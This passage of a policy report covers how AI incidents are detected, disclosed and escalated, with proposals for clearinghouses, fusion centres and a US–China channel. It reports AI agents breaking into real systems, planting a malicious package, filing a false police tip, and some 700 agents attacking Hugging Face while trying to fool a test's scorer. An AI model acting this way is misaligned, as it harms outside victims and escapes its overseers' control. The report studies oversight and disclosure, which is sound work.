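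Anthropic was slower with its milder cases. It told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, the State Department on 8 October and the White House on 9 October, the day it published its report. These dates suggest it timed the notices around publication, although it may just have needed time to check what had happened.

A developer can reasonably object that hurried accounts are sometimes wrong. Anthropic published its account of the three break-ins six days after finding them. It explained that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model.

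Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers reran the PyPI case with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what the model claimed to believe.

However, the error was in the explanation. In its later assessment, Anthropic did not retract its public account of which kinds of systems Claude had entered and how. Victims need those facts first because they have to change passwords and look for missing data. The risk of a wrong explanation is therefore no reason to delay the short first notice suggested earlier.

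### Whether the incidents are overblown

Some commentators argue that these incidents have received far more attention than they deserve. The State Department processed none of the visa applications. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic judged its milder cases to have had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

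Serious incidents also look rare relative to the amount of activity. Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million of the transcripts it searched. That figure understates the risk, though, because most of those transcripts probably came from work in which the model had no reason to attack anyone. Of the 141,006 hacking tests in the first search, six led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran a million such tests a year should expect about 43 of them to lead to break-ins.

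Other people's defences also limited the harm. PyPI's security system removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. The security system had no information that the package came from an Anthropic test.

Even if the harm was small, the delays suggest how long a worse incident might go unnoticed. More serious incidents do not always come to light sooner. The Hugging Face attack did, but Anthropic took longer to notice break-ins at real organisations than to notice the false tip.

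### Who pays outsiders and who lets them in

Each remedy for these conflicts of interest depends on someone's money and someone's permission.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who controls access | What it can help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigation by invitation | Varies; METR took no fee from OpenAI | The developer | Explaining an incident that people already know about |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | The developer | Seeing alarms early and asking about them |
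| Auditors | Usually the company under audit | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | Testing whether monitors and procedures work |
| Whistleblower protection | The employee still bears much of the risk | The employee | Exposing what a company knows but hides |
| Victims' reporting channels | Whoever runs the channel | The victim | Finding effects outside the company |
| Regulators' access to logs | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | The law | Checking dates and decisions |

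METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented test of the first remedy. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to have the models read the transcripts. They acknowledge that the models made errors in this work.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

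OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limitations of this selection, it provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. Without that check, readers would have had to trust OpenAI's selection.

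OpenAI also controlled the scope. It set the dates, added one of the seven questions, and could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work. The investigators could not examine the notes that agents left in May, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of why the company failed to act on its warnings.

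Wijk and colleagues worked without a fee but still had a conflict of interest, because investigators who depend on developers for future invitations have a reason to soften their criticism. They write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

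The Decoder describes METR's proposal for fuller investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. These could take weeks or months. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this proposal. It runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Before the investigation began, collecting the transcripts led Anthropic to discover the January break-in.

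An embedded evaluator works inside the company continuously instead of arriving after an incident. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator who saw the alarm of 27 June could have asked why the run was continuing. The usefulness of embedded evaluators would depend largely on whether they can see alarms as they arrive, publish without permission and keep their posts after making themselves unpopular. The promises are too recent to show results.

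In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors, who check whether a company does what it claims to do. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to The Pulse of NH. An auditor could test a monitor by planting staged incidents in the logs without telling the staff who run it. If the monitor caught 12 out of 20, its estimated sensitivity would be 60%, with a 95% range of about 36% to 81%. The result would depend on the quality of the staged incidents, and an auditor whose client can replace it may be tempted to choose easy ones.

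Whistleblower protection can help only if an employee knows about the incident. Nobody at Anthropic could have reported the false tip before 28 September, if that is when the company learned of it. At OpenAI, several people knew about the message board before the attack. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Agents leaving each other notes would probably not have qualified, so a cautious engineer might have stayed silent. No whistleblower is known to have revealed any of the six cases.

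Victims can report an attack without the developer's permission, but they may not know whom to tell. On 17 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The companies might have connected their investigations sooner if there had been a shared channel for victims to ask every developer to check its logs for particular addresses and accounts, though such a channel would do little for victims who don't notice an attack.

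Regulators could check the logs for themselves to see when a developer discovered an incident. They would need only a record of each serious alarm, who examined it and what they decided, not 50 petabytes of data. For the Hugging Face attack, this record would have included the alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Developers would have to keep it in a form that neither their staff nor their agents could alter.

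The White House's demand for immediate disclosure does not go this far. Its Super Intelligence Force warned that it would not tolerate late reports but, as RMF24 notes, did not specify any penalties. A government can also gather its own evidence by running tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. Because the institute ran the tests itself, it did not have to wait for Anthropic to search its logs.

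### How many incidents nobody has found

Outsiders sometimes find incidents on their own. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. If outsiders keep a list of such findings, the overlap method described earlier for misuse can also estimate how many of these incidents both they and the developer have missed.

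Suppose that in one year a developer lists 40 incidents, outsiders list 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

developer's list × outsiders' list / number on both = 40 × 25/10 = 100.

The two lists together contain 40 + 25 - 10 = 55 different incidents, so 45 of the estimated 100 are on neither list. Because the overlap is small, the estimated total has a 95% range of roughly 70 to 150 from chance alone.

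As before, the estimate assumes that the two sides find incidents independently. This will often be untrue, because outsiders may know about some incidents only from the developer's announcements, which makes the overlap too large. Outsiders may also fail to recognise that two entries describe the same event if the developer doesn't name the victims. Anthropic left the affected organisations unnamed in its October report, partly at their request, and OpenAI lets victims decide whether it names them.

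| Situation | Developer's list | Outsiders' list | On both | Estimated total | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists, matched correctly | 40 | 25 | 10 | 100 | 45 |
| Outsiders learned of 5 shared incidents only from the developer, so those come off their list | 40 | 20 | 5 | 160 | 105 |
| Anonymity had hidden 2 further matches | 40 | 25 | 12 | 83 | 30 |

Incidents that leave no trace outside the company are harder to count. Suppose 20 of the developer's 40 incidents were of this kind. The other 20 give an estimate of 20 × 25/10 = 50 incidents that outsiders could have found. But we can't tell from the lists what share of the purely internal incidents the developer catches. If it catches 40% of those too, there were 50, and the overall total is still 100. If it catches only 10%, there were 200, for a total of 250. If it catches 80%, there were 25, for a total of 75.

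As with misuse, the estimate will probably be too low more often than too high, because both sides tend to find the same conspicuous incidents. Each side also searches harder after reading the other's announcements, as Anthropic did in July, which can increase the overlap. To correct for these effects, somebody would have to record who found each incident first and how, and see the victims' names in confidence to match the lists properly.

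## Who receives a warning and what happens next

Finding an incident or a dangerous new ability does little good unless the news reaches someone who can act on it. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix sent his headquarters a memo about suspicious students at Arizona flight schools, but nobody acted on it before the 11 September attacks. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board, but the news did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response in time.

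A useful measure of detection has to include whether warnings reach someone who can act in time. Suppose monitors catch 80% of dangerous events, but only half of the warnings reach such a person in time. The system then provides a usable warning for 40% of events. If monitors caught 90% of events, that figure would rise to 45%. If they still caught 80% but three-quarters of the warnings arrived in time, it would rise to 60%.

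### A clearinghouse, step by step

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a clearinghouse for the US government. This body would receive reports, assess them and pass them to those who can act. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for good or for serious harm, such as finding flaws in software. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, so the maker can fix it before criminals hear of it.

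1. A "finder" discovers the capability. This may be the developer, a tester it has hired, a government evaluator or an independent researcher. Developers would have a legal duty to report, and others could report voluntarily.
2. The finder sends a standard form to a "coordinator", which is the clearinghouse itself.
3. The coordinator's staff check what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is.
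4. They pass serious reports to a working group for that danger, led by one agency.
5. The "defenders" in the group verify the finding and respond. They include agencies, AI developers, cloud providers and others, such as companies that make DNA to order.

The form would cover the model's identity, the results of all dual-use tests, the developer's precautions and the computing power behind the model. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because thieves could use these to build a competing model. The coordinator could also keep testers' names and detailed response plans from the wider group.

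For the assessment, O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a method that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software flaws. The method labels each flaw with the response it needs, such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act", instead of giving it a score. Officials would still have to agree on what their terms mean, since one might take "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

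The health department would lead on biological weapons, CISA on cyberattacks and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. No existing agency was an obvious choice to handle models that act by themselves, so the coordinator would do it. Warnings of a threat that could kill hundreds of people or more would go to the President and the National Security Council.

Secrecy is meant to give defenders time, which lasts until attackers both know that the capability exists and can get a model that has it. In one hypothetical scenario, a developer finds during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. CISA confirms this, and agencies use the model to find and fix the weaknesses. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. This outcome depends on the year's lead, and a lead over the next developer can be much shorter.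 In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with nearly the same general ability 15 days apart, though a hostile state may be further behind.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At the top of that range, each employee would handle slightly more than one report a week. The estimate holds only if the definition of a reportable capability is narrow. The developer in the earlier example, whose agents tried to get around a restriction 100 times a week, would send 5,200 reports a year if it had to report every attempt.

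### What became of the proposal

The plan built on an executive order by President Biden that required developers to send some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) gave a shorter version of the plan. It put the coordinator in that bureau and warned that the next administration might overturn the order. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

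Several of the agencies have changed too. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which remains part of NIST and tests models by agreement with their developers. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which O'Brien and colleagues listed among the defenders against AI-driven deception, no longer exist.

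Since October 2026, federal guidance has called for developers to report incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA, while state laws name other recipients. Developers therefore have more places to send a warning than in 2024, but no federal law makes one office responsible for passing it on to the others.

Some findings do reach the government. On 3 December, officials and six companies discussed AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Someone had therefore assessed a new capability, as the coordinator was supposed to arrange, but outsiders can't judge the assessment from that one statement. At the same meeting, the companies agreed to hire outside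 auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

### A fusion centre and a weekly council

Some warnings make sense only to people who have information from both AI developers and intelligence agencies. A developer can test how well its model designs proteins, but doesn't know which technical problem is holding up a hostile state's weapons programme. Intelligence officers may know that, but they can't see what the model can do or what its users ask for.

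*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where government and company analysts with security clearances would combine company data with government intelligence, starting with biology. Hersman used to direct the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. Companies would contribute suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and test results. The government would contribute intelligence, including less classified versions for staff without full clearance. The centre could not collect foreign intelligence or enforce domestic law, and nobody could use what companies shared to punish them.

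Her main example is a dispute that began on 12 June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, and restored the models on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went along. The dispute is good evidence that they needed an agreed procedure, though a clearinghouse might also have supplied one.

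Hersman would also keep identifiable user logs out of the centre. This protects customers but makes some attackers harder to find. If someone splits a plan between four developers, as in the earlier example, analysts can connect the parts only if the developers provide a way to match accounts, such as scrambled payment details.

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council of technical leaders from the main developers and senior security officials. It would meet every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. Members would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what to do if it were true. The council would send its assessment to one White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or alert the President. Easterly says this would need no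 new agency or law.

Easterly points to warnings before 11 September, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. She picked these cases because disasters followed, so we can't tell from them how many equally worrying signs were not followed by disaster. A council would have to sort through those signs too. But a weekly meeting could have helped with the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI had brought the alarm of 27 June to it, since at least two meetings would have taken place between then and the break-in on 11 July.

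| | Clearinghouse | Fusion centre | Weekly council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles a warning | Officials who send it to specialist agencies | Government and company analysts with clearances | Security chiefs and developers' technical leaders |
| What it handles best | A definite test result | Clues that need classified intelligence to interpret | Weak signs from several places |
| Speed | Hours or days | Continuous, for the few people with clearance | Up to a week before the next meeting |
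| Power to act | Only what the agencies already have | Only what its members already have | One official can order tests and start a response |

The three could work together, with the clearinghouse taking in reports, the fusion centre explaining the difficult ones and the council deciding what to do about the worst. All three would be too slow for an attack that takes hours, so the developer still has to be able to stop such an attack itself.

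### Who should hear, and how much

A single address helps a researcher who doesn't know which agency to tell. Sending a warning to several agencies makes it less likely that everyone who receives it overlooks or ignores it, but it also makes leaks more likely. If each agency has an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one of ten agencies leaks it is about 18%. One compromise is a single form that at first goes automatically to only the coordinator and the lead agency for that danger.

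The choice between a regulator and a neutral body depends on the kind of report. NASA's experience with pilots suggests that people admit mistakes more readily to an agency that can't punish them, and O'Brien and colleagues list this as an advantage of placing the coordinator in NIST. But a legal duty to report needs someone to enforce it. The neutral body could receive the reports while a regulator checks only whether they arrived on time.

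Publishing a warning alerts attackers, but it also reaches overlooked defenders, such as the organisations that could not check their systems after the GTG-1002 attacks. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar deadline for AI capabilities would stop officials from keeping a finding secret indefinitely, though they might publish only a summary if the danger remained.

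Other countries may need the warning too. Hersman thinks a fully joint centre would take too long to negotiate and suggests links between national bodies, such as NIST's AI centre and the UK's AI Security Institute. Such links leave out most countries, including some whose systems an American model may enter.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China is the hardest case because the US and Chinese governments may each suspect that the other's accident is an attack. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had broken in, but it didn't know whose agent it was. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, a prompt explanation from the US government might have prevented a crisis.

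Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before a summit in September 2026. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. The two statements, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share.

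Progress since then has been mostly verbal. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no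 details about them.

None of these accounts describes the incident channel in operation. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised entry into the other country's systems would probably meet that threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher one, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would probably not meet Chan's threshold.

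Triolo's first condition matters most, because Washington can't warn Beijing on 18 June about a break-in that OpenAI doesn't discover until August. To give a warning, a government that does know also has to admit that a company under its authority caused the problem. It may admit this if it expects the other side to find out anyway and assume the worst.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose that at 10:00 on a Monday, a hired tester finds that an unreleased model can take control of a common type of water-treatment equipment. The developer plans to release the model in 30 days. The limits and times below are invented.

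| Step | Time limit | Completed | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer confirms the result and reports it | 24 hours | Tuesday, 09:00 | Its lawyers want more time, and the tester's contract forbids going to the government |
| The coordinator assesses the report and marks it "Act" | 4 hours | Tuesday, 12:00 | Nobody on duty can judge the evidence |
| The coordinator alerts CISA and the agency responsible for water | 1 hour | Tuesday, 12:30 | The water specialists have no security clearance |
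| CISA repeats the test | 48 hours | Thursday, 11:00 | CISA lacks access to the model or the equipment |
| Officials and the developer agree on a response | 12 hours | Thursday, 18:00 | Nobody has the power to delay the release |
| The manufacturer issues a fix | 14 days | Day 17 | The manufacturer has gone out of business |
| Water companies install the fix | 60 days | Day 77 | Small companies have no staff to do it |

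The decision comes 80 hours after the warning, and the repairs take another 74 days. If the developer keeps to its schedule, it will release the model 47 days before the last water company is safe. Thursday's decision is therefore mainly whether to delay the release or remove the dangerous ability.

This developer's delay helps only until somebody else has a similar model. If that happens on day 120, the water companies finish their repairs with 43 days to spare. But if the lawyers hold the report for three weeks and CISA waits four weeks for access to the model, the repairs finish on day 126, six days too late.

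Attacks in progress need different deadlines, because an attacker who steals a database within six hours has finished before the developer's first deadline. The coordinator would need a telephone line for such cases and a rule that defenders can act before the paperwork arrives.

### Testing the whole path

The easiest way to test a warning channel is to call every contact outside working hours and see who answers. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow tested it by sending each other messages every hour. The US–China channel could start with test calls before the two governments agree on which incidents it covers. A working line may still go unused in a crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

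A planted test event checks more of the path. An inspector sends in an invented but realistic capability report, without telling the people who handle it that it is a test, and records when each step finishes. Some reports should come from an unknown researcher, some should arrive on a weekend, and some should concern a danger that no agency is clearly responsible for. A few should be harmless, so that the inspector can identify an office that marks everything "Act".

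The inspector needs many tests to show that the path is reliable, because a path that loses a quarter of all reports would still deliver ten in a row about 6% of the time. The inspector should also stop the test before it causes real harm, and prepare the cancellation in advance. In January 2018 a worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to people's phones, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction.

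Tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis, are better for finding out who would make a hard decision. Hersman recommends them for both daily operations and emergencies. Their results are useful only if someone fixes the faults they reveal. In 2019 the US health department led an exercise called Crimson Contagion, about an imagined influenza pandemic that began in China. It revealed confusion about which agency was in charge, and much of that confusion returned when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

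### Leaks, single points of failure and missing powers

An office that collects reports of dangerous capabilities will attract spies. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held security plans for chemical plants, and CISA is a candidate for the coordinator's role. Leaving training methods out of the reports limits what a thief could copy, but attackers would still learn what to try from even a short description of what a model can do. The office should hold as little detail as it can and delete what it no longer needs.

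A central office can also misjudge a report or fail to answer it. O'Brien and colleagues intend the office as a minimum and would let companies keep contacting other agencies directly. An automatic deadline would also help, so that a report could go straight to the lead agency if the office doesn't respond within four hours. In Wuhan, local officials blocked the formal channel, and the news got out through a leak. Deliberate obstruction of this kind calls for a second route that the first office doesn't control.

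Security agencies may prefer to use a dangerous capability rather than defend against it. The NSA knew for years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying. After hackers stole and published the NSA's tool, others built it into the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted dozens of English hospital trusts. Hersman would keep her proposed centre separate from intelligence collection but still involve technical agencies such as the NSA, which already receives voluntary incident reports. A civilian agency required to tell the affected companies by a fixed date would be a better safeguard than a promise of separation.

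Finally, a warning may reach officials who have no power to act on it. Kraprayoon and colleagues say their plan places no restrictions on how companies conduct their activities. Even without power to restrict companies, a warning lets manufacturers fix equipment and DNA suppliers improve their checks, but it doesn't let anyone delay a release. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 shows that the government can force a developer to act, but a developer that expects to lose its product after reporting a problem has a reason to report less. Hersman's ban on using shared information for punishment would not remove that reason, because an emergency order to withdraw a model can cost a company as much as a fine. The law could instead state in advance what evidence justifies such an order, how long it lasts and how the developer can appeal, so that developers know what might happen if they report a problem.
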